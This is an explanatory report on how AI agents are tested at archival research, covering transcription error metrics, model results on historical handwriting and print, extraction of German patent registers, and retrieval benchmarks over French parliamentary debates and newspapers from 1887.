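# Evaluating AI Agents on Archival Research and Data That Is Not Online

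## What does archival research involve, and what would a test of it measure?

Archival research is the study of the past through primary sources, such as the ledgers, letters, registers, maps and photographs that people made at the time. Historians rely on it, as do economists who need figures from before governments gathered statistics. The work is slow, and researchers have begun to ask how much of it AI agents could do. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) working in a loop with tools such as search, file access and code. Researchers test agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for archival work is harder to write than one for programming, partly because much of the evidence is not online and two historians can read the same ledger and disagree about what it shows.

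### One question, from records to argument

Economic historians care about the wages of London building workers around 1700, for example, because of their possible role in the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen has argued that high wages and cheap energy together gave British employers a reason to mechanise, and London builders' pay is core evidence for his claim that wages were high.

Archival researchers first have to work out which documents might exist. To find out what builders earned, for example, they need to know who paid them, who recorded the payments, and whether the records survived. Institutions that put up large buildings kept accounts, and in the early 1930s Elizabeth Gilboy spent two years copying wage rates from the records of English estates and institutions, including Westminster Abbey and Greenwich Hospital. Most later work draws on her figures. But Stephenson (2016),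 in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, found that by the middle of the seventeenth century such institutions had largely stopped hiring builders directly and instead paid contractors, who paid the workers. At the Middle Temple, one of London's legal societies, the last evidence of direct hiring dates from April 1614. A mason's actual wage would be in the contractor's own books, and private account books that record wages are rare.

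Finding such a book means working through catalogues and finding aids, which describe what a collection holds, usually by box or folder rather than by document. Archives tend to arrange records by the body that created them, so the researcher has to guess whose files a wage book ended up in. The online catalogue of the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) covered 19% of its holdings in 2003 and 95% in 2016, according to NARA's *95%* (2016). But even when a box is described online, the researcher still has to search the pages inside it, and some collections had no useful description for a very long time. Between 1652 and 1815 the British took about 500,000 papers from captured ships. The National Archives, the UK government's archive in London, describes them as "largely unknown for centuries" and is cataloguing and digitising them with the University of Oldenburg in a project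 that runs from 2018 to 2037.

Getting access to the records comes next and can take months. The National Archives of Australia's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) says that staff usually have 90 business days to decide whether an applicant may see a record. They met the legal deadline for about 80% of the 14,859 applications that needed a decision that year. Someone who then orders a scan may wait up to 30 more business days. Access can also cost money. The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists a price of £48.87 for a full check of one British military service record, plus £1.04 for each page copied.

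In the London case, a contractor's books did survive. Stephenson (2019), in *A Page in the Life of William Kempster*, described how she turned the "day books" of Kempster, a mason contractor at St Paul's Cathedral, into data. They run to about 300 pages, mostly weekly lists of men's names, days worked and pay. The volumes were too fragile, and the scribbles too hasty, for her to let anyone else do the typing. She entered each line exactly as written, with pay in shillings and pence, and only then converted the amounts to daily and weekly pay. She kept a copy of the raw version, reconciled or dropped the blanks Kempster had left, and ended with five comparable annual sets of accounts.

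Small decisions at this stage can change the result. On some lines Kempster's tally shows five days of work but his payment covers six, or the other way round. Suppose a man received 15 shillings (180 pence). His daily wage was 30 pence if he worked six days, but 36 pence, a fifth more, if he worked five. A misread digit causes the same kind of error, which carries through every later sum.

Judging a source's reliability is a separate task from reading it correctly. Stephenson does not question the accuracy of Gilboy's transcription, but she argues that the "day rates" in institutional accounts were the prices contractors charged their clients, margin included, and that the men's wages were 20 to 30% lower.

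The last stage is argument, which requires more evidence than any one ledger can provide. To work out a yearly income from a daily wage, a historian also needs to know how many days people worked. Stephenson, in *Looking for work?*, found that London construction workers worked far fewer days than earlier scholars had assumed. From the lower wages, she concluded that London paid less than Amsterdam, and little more than the rest of north-western Europe until 1780. Allen (2018), in *Real wages once more*, replied that her estimate was unpersuasive, and that any correction her evidence required would barely change England's position relative to the rest of the world.

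### What "messy" means

People who build tests of archival research often call their sources messy, which can refer to at least five different faults: poor images, changing layouts and units, missing records, conflicting accounts, and unclear provenance (the traceable path from a claim back to the document and page that support it). Kempster's books have nearly all of these faults.

Poor images are the most obvious problem. *Chronos* (Hufe, Griesshaber and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI assistant for historians, describes old newspapers in which faded print sits in dense columns and an article may break off and resume elsewhere on the page. Layout causes problems even when the image is sharp. Kempster usually gave each week a double page, but when he ran short of space he squeezed in as many as four weeks. Position on the page also carries meaning. *Towards AI Economic History* gives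 the example of a German patent register from 1896 in which the heading for bakery patents appears once and applies to entries on the following page. Ordinary optical character recognition (OCR), which converts an image of text into machine-readable text, keeps the words but loses much of that arrangement.

There is a gap of more than three years between Kempster's two volumes, and in some weeks he recorded the days but not the pay. His tallies and payments conflict with each other, and both differ from the cathedral's accounts. A newcomer is least likely to notice problems with provenance. At least two people wrote in the day books, and several of the modern wage series that Stephenson traced rest on the same transcriptions. One scholar, for example, used another's series, which was a moving average of Gilboy's numbers. An agent that found similar wages in four publications and treated them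 as four independent confirmations might be counting Gilboy's numbers four times.

These faults call for different abilities. A blurred scan tests whether the agent can read a poor image, while a missing volume tests whether it will say that it cannot answer. A benchmark with "messy" in its description could test either ability.

### Where the sources are

For an agent, the practical question about any source is whether it can get at it. A source can be in one of five states:

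- Machine-readable online. Anyone can search and copy the text, as with the transcripts of Holocaust survivors' testimony that The National Archives published in 2025–26.
- Online only as page images. The scan is free to view, but somebody or something still has to read it.
- Behind a paywall or login. The National Archives sends readers who want the British censuses of 1841 to 1921, or soldiers' records from the First World War, to companies such as Ancestry and Findmypast, which usually charge.
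- Digital but held offline. The Dutch archive known as the CABR contains files on people whom the authorities investigated for collaboration with the German occupiers. It runs to 30 million pages, according to Euronews (2025). Its custodians meant to put the first files online in January 2025 and held back after a warning from the data protection authority. As NIOD's *The War in Court Consortium* explains, researchers have since February 2026 been able to consult the digitised part on two computers in the reading room of NIOD, the Dutch institute for war studies. The Huygens Institute supplies text recognition for these files, so software can search them, but only in a reading room.
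- On paper only.

The last state is by far the most common. NARA's *Record Group Explorer* lists 462 million scans online as of April 2026, or 3.78% of an estimated 12.2 billion pages of textual records. NARA estimates the total by multiplying the volume of its records in cubic feet by an average of 2,500 pages per cubic foot. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets a target of 750 million pages online by 2030, about 6% of today's total.

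The UK's National Archives says that people can view online or download around 7% of its records. The figure depends heavily on the unit used. *What is Discovery?*, a page about the archive's catalogue, lists nine million of 22 million records as available to download, or about 41%. The most likely explanation is that this count treats a one-page will and a thick departmental file as one record each. Estonia's national archive, Rahvusarhiiv (2026), had 43.9 million images online at the end of 2025 and estimates that they make up about 5% of its holdings.

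The 5% that the Estonian archive has digitised includes practically all of its most heavily used collections. Archives start by digitising what people ask for, which often means records of family history and military service. A benchmark that draws only on online sources will therefore lean towards heavily used material and underrepresent the records where a historian might expect to find something new.

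The availability of a source can also change. In April 2026 The National Archives put almost 1,000 files on the Northern Ireland Troubles online, free of charge; until then readers had to go to Kew, in west London, to see them. Permission to read a file does not necessarily include permission to give it to a commercial model. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, Ferrara (2026) tells economic historians to check this before they choose a model or write a prompt. Test designers face the same restrictions if they want to include such material.

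### Agents, harnesses and scores

A language model cannot order a file or enlarge a scan on its own. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can greatly affect results in archival work, where the same model may do well if it can zoom in on a line of handwriting and badly if it receives the whole page as one small image. A harness that relies on a live catalogue also adds noise, because the catalogue may fail. The National Archives reported that bot traffic had disrupted its catalogue search during 2025–26.

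Each task in a benchmark needs a way to tell success from failure. The simplest is an answer key, the recorded correct answer. Because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, evaluators usually repeat each task and report pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed. Some also report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so an agent with a pass@1 of 50% has a pass@3 of 87.5%.

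For archival work, pass@1 is a better measure of an agent's usefulness than the higher pass@3 score. A programmer can run all three attempts and keep the one that works, but a historian with three different totals for the same wage bill has to go back to the ledger to find out which, if any, is right.

### What a machine can check

Programming and mathematics suit automatic scoring because the score does not depend on anything outside the computer. An evaluator can score a software repair by running the program's tests to see whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. In mathematics, a researcher can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts or rejects each step without an answer key.

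No automated test can check the claim that London masons earned 20 to 30% less than historians thought. Hufe and colleagues argue that a single metric can rarely capture the most important contributions in history, and that expert historians have to judge them. *Towards AI Economic History* is more hopeful about automation. It argues that historical research needs no laboratory experiments because the past has already happened and the surviving sources are finite and, in principle, contain the answers.

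Both are right about different questions. Kempster's book records that John Tuckey finished the flight of steps at the west front of St Paul's on 24 August 1709, and a program can compare an agent's answer with that date. Anthropic offers a useful rule that, in a good task, two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. The question of whether London was a high-wage city fails this rule, because Stephenson and Allen are both experts and would reach different verdicts.

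The rule leads designers to test the middle stages of the research process, where answers are short and checkable. That is reasonable, but an agent that succeeds at one stage may still fail at the whole process. An agent that got each of the seven stages right nine times in ten, with independent errors, would complete all seven a little under half the time. The stages that are easiest to score may also not be the most important. A designer could photograph Kempster's pages, ask for the average daily pay in 1709 and mark the reply against Stephenson's database. That would be a fair test of reading, conversion and arithmetic, but it would not show whether the agent, given only the cathedral's accounts, would have noticed that the "wages" in them were a contractor's prices.

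## How accurately can models read old documents and turn them into data?

Reading a page and copying its contents into a table are the easiest stages of archival work to score, because a researcher can compare the result with a correct version character by character. Most tests of these skills give the model the right page, so they don't measure whether it can find that page. Models now read and copy some documents very well, but the same models get most of the characters wrong on others.

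### Counting errors

The usual measure is the character error rate (CER), which divides the number of single-character edits needed to correct a transcript by the length of the correct text:

CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of characters the model replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

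Suppose a line in a mason's wage book reads "Jno Tuckey 5 days 12s 6d" and a model returns "Jno Tucky 6 days 12s 6d." The model has dropped an "e", changed the 5 to a 6 and added a full stop after "6d". The correct line has 24 characters, counting spaces, so the CER is 3/24, or 12.5%. Three of the six words contain an error, so the WER is 50%.

CER weights these three errors equally, but an economic historian would not. The full stop is harmless and the misspelt name is a nuisance, but the wrong digit changes the result. 12s 6d is 150 pence, and the error lowers Tuckey's daily pay from 30 pence to 25.

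An error rate that would be excellent for prose can be too high for figures. If a model misreads 1% of digits at random, about 6% of six-digit numbers will contain a mistake. At that rate, a ledger page with 200 digits has only a 13% chance of being transcribed without error, and a sum of the whole page depends on every digit.

CER also has no upper limit. An empty transcript scores 100%, since every character is missing, but a model that adds text can do much worse. In *METATR*, a test of text recognition in 29 languages, Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) recorded a CER of 1,666% for one small open model on Vietnamese pages, which means it produced many times more text than the pages contain. Boillet and her co-authors ignore differences in capitalization, while other researchers count every difference, so CERs from different studies are often not comparable.

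### Handwriting

The best results for handwriting come from English-language documents of the 18th and 19th centuries. Humphries (2025), in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, reported a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that he ran with Lianne Leddy. They had the model transcribe the same 50 documents ten times. The set contained letters, legal papers, minutes and journals from North America and Britain, about 10,000 words in all.

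Gemini had a character error rate (CER) of 1.67% and a word error rate of 4.42% when every difference counted as an error. Excluding capitals, punctuation and other ambiguous cases lowered the rates to 0.69% and 1.33%. For comparison, Humphries cites a study from the 1980s in which experienced typists copying typewritten text averaged a CER of 0.95% and novices 3.2%. Other companies' models did much worse at the time, with strict CERs of 4.28% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.81% for OpenAI's model.

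Gemini also makes different kinds of errors from a typist. Typists mostly hit the wrong key, which leaves a visible mistake. In 61% of its errors, Gemini replaced what was on the page with something statistically more likely, for example by correcting a writer's bad spelling. A proofreader can easily miss these errors because the result looks like good English. Only 6% of the errors were in names and numbers, but these are the errors that damage a dataset. Context seldom helps to prevent them because a sentence usually makes equal sense with 1765 or 1766 in it.

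In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries (2026) looked for a way to find the remaining mistakes without checking the whole transcript. Gemini's transcript had 139 wrong words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. He ran Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on the same images and flagged the 374 places, about 4% of the text, where either new transcript differed from the first. Checking only those places against the images found 106 of the 139 errors, and correcting them brought the lenient CER to 0.23%.

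In the other 33 places, all three models made the same mistake, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Three of the 33 were dates or numbers. So agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, as with the wage series built on Gilboy's figures.

Boillet and colleagues argue that text recognition is still unsolved. They picked 453 images from 17 existing datasets, including Arabic scientific manuscripts, Dutch ships' logs and German administrative records from as early as 1470. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the 16 systems they tested, but its character error rate (CER) was still 28.5% on handwriting and 17.6% on print.

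Both results can be true because the documents differ so much. In the same test, Gemini had a CER of 4.3% on one set of handwritten English pages, 23.3% on a more mixed English set, and 67.2% on Khmer. Each set had only about ten pages, so the individual figures are rough, but sampling error cannot explain a range that wide. Settings probably account for some of the gap as well. Boillet and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same two-sentence instruction and mostly kept the default settings. Humphries wrote a detailed prompt and found that Gemini did up to 75% better with its "thinking" (the text a model generates before it answers) set to the minimum.

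In *METATR*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a character error rate (CER) of 53.5% on print but only 31.2% on handwriting. Print is usually more legible, so this result suggests that recognising letters is not the only difficulty. A full-page CER also penalises a model for skipping a column or reading the columns in the wrong order, even if every word it transcribes is correct.

There is less evidence for medieval handwriting, and the results vary more. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) describes a December 2025 test of Gemini 3 Pro on court records. Three cases had a word error rate below 30%, which the project counted as acceptable. In nine, the transcript had the wrong number of lines, and for two the model returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced no reasonable transcripts. *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* reports better results on the registers of the Crown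 of Aragon. By February 2026, Gemini's transcription was better than that of a specialised model that a researcher had trained on 60 documents from the archive.

The researcher had trained that specialised model on Transkribus, the best-known service for transcribing historical documents. In *The new Text Titan I ter and how it compares to ChatGPT*, a post on the service's blog, Noble reports that Transkribus's own general model makes roughly a third as many errors as the best language model tested. Its CER is 10.8% against 35.0% on handwriting, and 3.9% against 10.2% on print.

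Transkribus sells subscriptions to the model and designed the test. The 2,000 test pages come from its collection of 7 million, and although it kept them out of training, its model was probably trained on many similar pages. The best rivals were versions of Gemini 2.5, which are older than the model that did so well for Humphries. Noble also counts a refusal to transcribe as a CER of 100%, so a model that refused a fifth of the pages and read the rest with a CER of 19% would average about 35%. Refusals are a real problem for a historian, but they don't show that a model reads badly.

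In an independent 2025 comparison, Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza found that language models matched Transkribus on historical English handwriting and beat it on Italian, but did worse on German and on multilingual collections. The Norwegian school MF quotes these findings in its guide to transcription tools.

### Scores by type of document

A historian choosing a model needs to know how it does on documents like their own. Hindermann, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *The RISE Humanities Data Benchmark*, describe a collection of small datasets, each with answers that people have verified by hand, and a tool that puts the same prompts to many models. RISE, a group at the University of Basel, publishes the results as they come in. In early October 2026 the best scores, out of 100, included these:

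| Documents | Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts in Fraktur, a German Gothic typeface (18th–19th century) | Transcribe | 99.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Index cards on blacklisted companies (1940s) | Extract data | 96.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Minutes of company meetings (1930s–1960s) | Extract data | 95.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Library catalogue cards (19th–20th century) | Extract data | 91.4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
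| Swiss business letters (20th century) | Extract data | 89.0 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| German manuscripts (15th century) | Transcribe | 88.4 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Printed bibliographies (20th century) | Extract data | 82.8 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Printed company lists (20th century) | Extract data | 61.2 | Grok 4.6 |

The tasks differ, so a gap of a few points between rows means little. But the lowest score in the table is for modern print, about 27 points below the score for 15th-century handwriting. The letters in a printed list of companies are presumably easy to read, but it is probably harder to work out which address, person or line of business belongs to which company and to put each in the right field.

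Newer models are not always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the top score for the blacklist cards eight months before the October results, and no model has beaten it since. On the business letters, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56, while the much smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 89. Results can also vary widely from one run to the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92 and 25 on the company minutes in a single week. Different settings or badly formatted output could explain the gap, but a historian who tried the model only once might have misjudged it.

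### Letters from the wrong century

A model can also make a text look older than it is. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from Russian books of the second half of the 18th century. The books use the Civil font, which Peter the Great introduced in 1708–10 and which dropped several medieval letters. The language models were accurate overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, had a CER of 3.36%, while Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, had 21.55% on a sample of the pages.

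The models modernised the spelling, as Levchenko expected, but several also inserted medieval letters that Peter's reform had removed decades before the books were published. Levchenko calls this over-historicisation. GPT-4o did it in 59% of files. In one line, it read the word десяти ("ten") but replaced the я with an obsolete letter. The old letters tend to appear where a medieval scribe would have used them.

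CER gives this kind of error the same weight as any other, so Levchenko added two metrics. The Historical Character Preservation Rate (HCPR) is the share of letters characteristic of the period, such as ѣ and the hard sign ъ, that the model reproduces correctly. The Archaic Insertion Rate (AIR) measures how often it inserts letters that were already obsolete. Both are needed because a model that modernised everything would have a perfect AIR, and one that inserted old letters indiscriminately might still have a high HCPR.

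Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show why both are useful. Levchenko's companion paper, *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, reports that it preserved the letter ї better than any other model, though it kept only 30.3% of them. It also inserted more archaic letters than any other model, about one per document. Claude 3.7 inserted none, but like every other model it usually turned ї into the more modern і.

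Levchenko suggests that the training texts are rarely dated, so models learn to associate unusual letters with "old" Russian in general rather than with a particular century. This is a guess, since outsiders cannot inspect the training data. A prompt in Russian that described the period significantly improved the preservation of genuine letters. It also reduced archaic insertions by 45%, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.20). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, anyone studying how spelling changed or dating a text by its letters should check for this error, because a low CER does not rule it out.

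### From text to records

Researchers often need to turn a transcript into a table. To count patents by town, for example, an economic historian needs one row per patent, with separate columns for the number, owner, place and date. Such a table is harder to score than a transcript because the model may have skipped some records and invented others. Evaluators must work out which true record, if any, each row corresponds to before they can check whether the row is right.

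Hufe and colleagues faced this problem when they tested Chronos-Extract, the part of their AI assistant that turns scans into datasets. They first compare the text of every extracted record with the text of every true one:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the same *S* + *D* + *I* as in the CER. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items from two lists, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8 count as matches. Unmatched true records count as missed, and unmatched extracted records count as extra. Precision (*P*) is the share of extracted records that have a match, recall (*R*) is the share of true records that the system found, and F1 combines the two as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

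This is a fairly lenient test of whether the system found the record. The garbled line about Tuckey has three edits in 24 characters, a similarity of 0.875, so it would count as found even though the number of days is wrong.

Hufe and colleagues had an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, run the workflow and a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the pages, because performance dropped when the agent loaded the images itself. The system had an F1 of 0.996 on 1,363 entries from German patent registers and 0.991 on 8,765 entries from French trade directories. Most of the extra records it produced for the directories were real entries that the human annotators had missed.

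On ten pages of American newspapers, the system found 305 of the 506 articles and headlines (60% recall) and returned 65 extra items, for an F1 of only 0.696. But it read the items it found about as accurately as it read the patents, with a character error rate of 1.8% on matched newspaper items and 2.0% on matched patents. The newspaper error rate was 53.1% over all the text, including missed items and items in the wrong order.

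Hufe and colleagues blame the layout, since the patents and directories have regular columns of short entries, while a newspaper page has broken-up articles. An unfamiliar typeface does not seem to be the problem, since F1 was 0.995 for patents in Fraktur and 0.997 for those in ordinary roman type. The explanation is plausible, but the matching rule exaggerates the contrast between how well the system finds articles and how accurately it reads them. If the system captured only half of an article, the similarity would be about 0.5, so the article would count as one missed record and one extra, and its errors would be left out of the 1.8% error rate.

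F1 can also be high even when the system fails on a whole column. In the directories, it got the house number exactly right in 95% of matched entries but the "title" field in only 5%, and it did no better on a field for facilities. The printers had often encoded titles and facilities in small symbols peculiar to the directory. A historian could use the dataset as it stands to study addresses but not titles, despite its F1 of 0.991.

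Exact matching is too strict for long fields. Only 37% of patent descriptions matched the true text exactly, but 92% reached a similarity of 0.8. That threshold would be too loose for numbers, because a six-digit number with one wrong digit has a similarity of 0.83 and would pass. Even under exact matching, the system got 99.9% of patent numbers right.

### The German patents

In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, Griesshaber and Streb (2025) turned 9,562 scans of the German registers into a dataset of all 306,070 patents listed for 1877 to 1918. When Streb and other colleagues built a database of German patents in the mid-2000s, they could not afford the labour to include them all, so they entered only about 68,700 long-lived ones, roughly a tenth of the total for 1877 to 1932.

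Their system sends each page separately to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returns the entries in reading order. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, flags entries that break off at the end of a column or page so the software can join the pieces. The same model then splits every entry into patent number, owner, place, title and date.

To check the quality, Griesshaber and Streb picked one random page from each of the 41 volumes and had two research assistants enter the data by hand. Many of the differences between the two versions, which they first thought the model had made up, turned out to be the assistants' mistakes, such as skipped entries and swapped digits. The assistants then corrected their version until nobody could find any more errors, and this became the standard for judging both the model's output and the assistants' original version. An entry or field counted as correct if it was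 at least 90% identical to the standard, so every digit of a six-digit patent number had to match.

| Share correct | Models | Research assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Entries found | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Patent number | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| Date | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Place | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Owner | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Title | 93.4% | 96.9% |

The percentages for individual fields cover only the entries that each side found. Gemini's transcripts had a lower character error rate than the assistants' on 27 of the 41 pages, a higher rate on 13, and the same rate on one. The assistants did better on owners and titles, mainly because they were told to keep the "long s", an old form of the letter that Gemini tended to modernise. That difference is unimportant for most economic research, and the models' lead on patent numbers matters more.

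Griesshaber and Streb call their evidence tentative. The models also had an advantage that the assistants did not, because Griesshaber and Streb refined the prompts by comparing the output with the same 41 pages they used for the final score. The models therefore probably did a little worse on the other 9,521 pages.

The models also made five serious errors in the 1,385 benchmark entries. In one, Gemini ended an entry with four words that are not on the page. In another, it wrote "Verkoksung" (coking), a plausible word for a patent, where the register has "Versteinung" (turning to stone). At the same rate, the whole dataset would contain around 1,100 such errors, though five cases are too few for a firm estimate.

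Nobody can check more than two million cells by hand, but the patents in the registers are numbered in sequence, so a duplicate or a number outside the volume's range indicates a mistake. For example, Gemini read patent 609 as 600 because the lower part of the 9 had printed faintly. The duplicate revealed the error, and an assistant corrected it from the scan. This check works only for patent numbers. A wrong date or town would usually go unnoticed, as would a wrong digit in a list of wages.

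The assistants needed about two hours per page, so the whole job would have taken them roughly 19,124 hours and cost at least €245,000 at the German minimum wage. The models did it within a day for 1,196 euros or dollars (the paper uses both currencies for this figure). Griesshaber and Streb conclude that their method was more than 795 times faster and 205 times cheaper. The speed figure compares the assistants' total working hours with one day of elapsed time, but a team of assistants could have divided the pages between them. Neither figure includes the time spent building the system and cleaning up its output.

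They also leave out the cost of checking the data's quality. Entering and correcting the 41 benchmark pages took about four hours per page, or 164 hours. At the minimum wage, that comes to roughly €2,100, nearly twice the model fees for all 9,562 pages.

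## Can agents find the right document in a large archive?

Griesshaber and Streb knew which patent registers they needed before they started, but historians usually don't know in advance which documents they need. Someone who wants to know how the French press covered a military bill in 1887 first has to find the articles among thousands of other documents. An agent that reads documents well can still fail at this stage.

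### Why search needs its own score

The simplest way to test a search is to ask a question and grade the answer, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent found the evidence. The answer may have come from the model's training data, or the agent may have found only some of the relevant documents.

*CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about a fixed collection of web documents. Without any tools, the agent answered only 4.58% of the questions correctly, so it could not rely on memory. But on a variant of the test, the percentage of questions each harness answered correctly was much higher than the percentage of relevant documents it retrieved. Missing some documents may be fine for a trivia question, but it is a bigger problem for a historian, because the missed documents may contradict the ones the agent found.

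*TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) argues that finding sources is a scholarly task in its own right, because historians have to inspect and cite them. It is also easier to mark, because a program can check whether the right document is in a list, while long answers usually need an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether they are correct. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026) compared such a judge with a historian on 50 answers. Given the original sources, the judge accepted all 20 answers the historian had accepted, but also 16 of the 30 the historian had rejected.

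### Recall@k and mean reciprocal rank

The main measure of search is recall@k, the share of the correct documents that appear in the first *k* results:

recall@k = (correct documents in the first *k* results) / (all correct documents)

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes account of how high the correct documents appear. In the usual version, each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct document, and the MRR is the average over all questions. Bian and her co-authors instead average over every correct document, with zero for any that the system did not return:

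score for one question = (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rankₙ) / *n*

Suppose three articles discuss the military bill, and a system lists them 1st, 4th and 20th. Recall@3 is 1/3 and recall@10 is 2/3. The usual reciprocal rank is a perfect 1, because the top result is correct. The stricter version gives (1 + 1/4 + 1/20)/3, or about 0.43. This version is more informative for a historian who needs all three articles.

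However, the maximum score on the stricter version is below 1. A system that ranked the three articles 1st, 2nd and 3rd would score only 0.61, and the maximum for a question with two correct documents is 0.75.

### A test set from 1887

HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic contains 3,386 French documents, all from 1887. Of these, 3,229 come from the record of debates in the Chamber of Deputies. The other 157 are reports on those debates from two newspapers, the monarchist *Le Gaulois* and the then-socialist *L'Intransigeant*. The text comes from OCR and contains many errors.

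A language model, Cohere's Command-A, wrote the questions. It wrote each single-source question from one passage of the debates, and each of the others from two passages that software had rated as similar in meaning, such as a newspaper report and the closest passage in the debates. One question asks how the press criticised the creation of university chairs and how this contrasted with the education minister's arguments in parliament.

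A historian helped refine the prompts, supplied examples and checked that the questions were factually and contextually sound. Pellet and colleagues acknowledge that only one person did this, so it is unclear how often a second historian would have agreed. They released 1,782 questions, and Bian and colleagues used 1,752.

The answer key for each question is the passage or passages the question came from. This makes scoring easy but can understate how well a system searches, because another document might answer the question equally well and still count as wrong. In an early test of single-source questions, the top ten results included the exact passage 76.4% of the time and a passage from the same day 86.2% of the time.

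The method can also make search look easier than it is. A later paper, *ORDER* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026), points out that questions written by a model may echo the wording of the source passages. Historians' own questions could be harder.

### How TRACE searches

TRACE is an agent that returns a ranked list of documents rather than an answer. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions, each aimed at one of the three publications. The question about university chairs would need at least one for the press and one for the debates.
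2. For each sub-question, the software searches by keyword, by meaning and, if there is a date, by date. Search by meaning compares numerical representations of the texts, so it can find a passage that shares no words with the question. To merge the lists, the software adds up 1/(60 + rank) for every list in which a document appears.
3. The agent reads the passages and accepts, rejects or holds each one. It writes a short reason for every acceptance. It can then run more searches, but it has to judge each batch of results before starting the next search.
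4. Once it has finished a sub-question, the model reconsiders the passages on hold in light of everything it has accepted. It also writes a briefing for the next sub-question and can revise the remaining plan.
5. Documents that the agent accepted for several sub-questions go to the top of the final list. The model breaks ties by comparing its own short reasons, without rereading the documents.

Searching in more than one way helps because the methods find different documents. On average, only 19% of the documents that appeared in the top 20 of either the keyword search or the meaning search appeared in both. Together the two searches found 78.9% of the correct documents, against 70.1% for the better one alone. *HistoRAG* (2026), which describes another search system for historians, found a similar pattern. A model that judged sources against the historian's research question also brought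 up material, particularly readers' letters, that neither kind of search would have prioritised.

In the final ranking, Bian and colleagues treat a document that the agent accepted for several sub-questions as confirmed by separate lines of investigation. But each search after the first begins with a briefing on the earlier ones, so an early mistake could influence later judgements.

### Results

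TRACE, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a recall@10 of 0.856 and an MRR of 0.653, and cost about two US cents per question. The highest possible MRR on the whole test is about 0.88, not 1, because every multi-source question has two correct documents.

| Type of question | Number | TRACE, recall@10 | Search by meaning, recall@10 | Keyword search, recall@10 | TRACE, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
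| One source | 889 | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.774 | 0.793 |
| Several sources, general | 529 | 0.889 | 0.665 | 0.596 | 0.560 |
| Sources linked by a person or event | 142 | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.623 | 0.472 |
| Comparison of viewpoints | 192 | 0.674 | 0.302 | 0.180 | 0.396 |
| All | 1,752 | 0.856 | 0.734 | 0.643 | 0.653 |

The agent was barely better than a single semantic search on questions about one source, and the search uses far fewer resources. The agent's advantage came from questions that need several sources. It did worst on comparisons, even though it accepted about 15 documents per comparison, roughly twice its overall average.

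Agents did not always outperform simpler search methods. Two other agents, A-RAG and MA-RAG, did worse than plain keyword search, with a recall@10 of 0.385 and 0.586. They are built to write answers and don't rank documents, so Bian and colleagues listed the documents in the order each agent found them, which may have lowered the scores. But even when every document the agents found was counted, they had found only 52% and 70% of the correct ones. HippoRAG 2 and LinearRAG, which first build a network of the names in the texts, did about as well as search by meaning.

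A stripped-down version of TRACE had a recall@10 of 0.688, also worse than search by meaning. Splitting the question added 8.9 percentage points, memory and replanning added 2.4, starting from the merged searches added 5.0, and putting passages on hold added 0.5. The language model was the same throughout, so these gains came from the harness.

The comparison probably favours TRACE somewhat, because its designers chose its settings while working on this collection but adapted the rival systems only enough to run them in French.

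Much of the difficulty arises because the debates contain more than 30 times as much text as the two newspapers combined. Even when both correct documents were newspaper reports, the debates filled 80.6% of the top three places in a basic search by meaning. To address this without an agent, Pellet and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a question needs the debates, then gave each relevant publication an equal share of the results. On 438 multi-source questions kept out of training, recall@10 rose from 56.2% to 73.1%.

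That figure is not directly comparable with TRACE's because the two systems used different questions and text representations. Still, the improvement suggests that choosing where to look is a large part of the task. There were only three places to choose from here, far fewer than in a national archive.

Better search also led to better answers. With the full method, the share of answers an LLM judge marked correct rose from 31.0% to 48.1%. The judge compared the answers with the original sources. This setup had been too lenient when checked against a historian, so both figures may be too high.

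### Where the missing documents went

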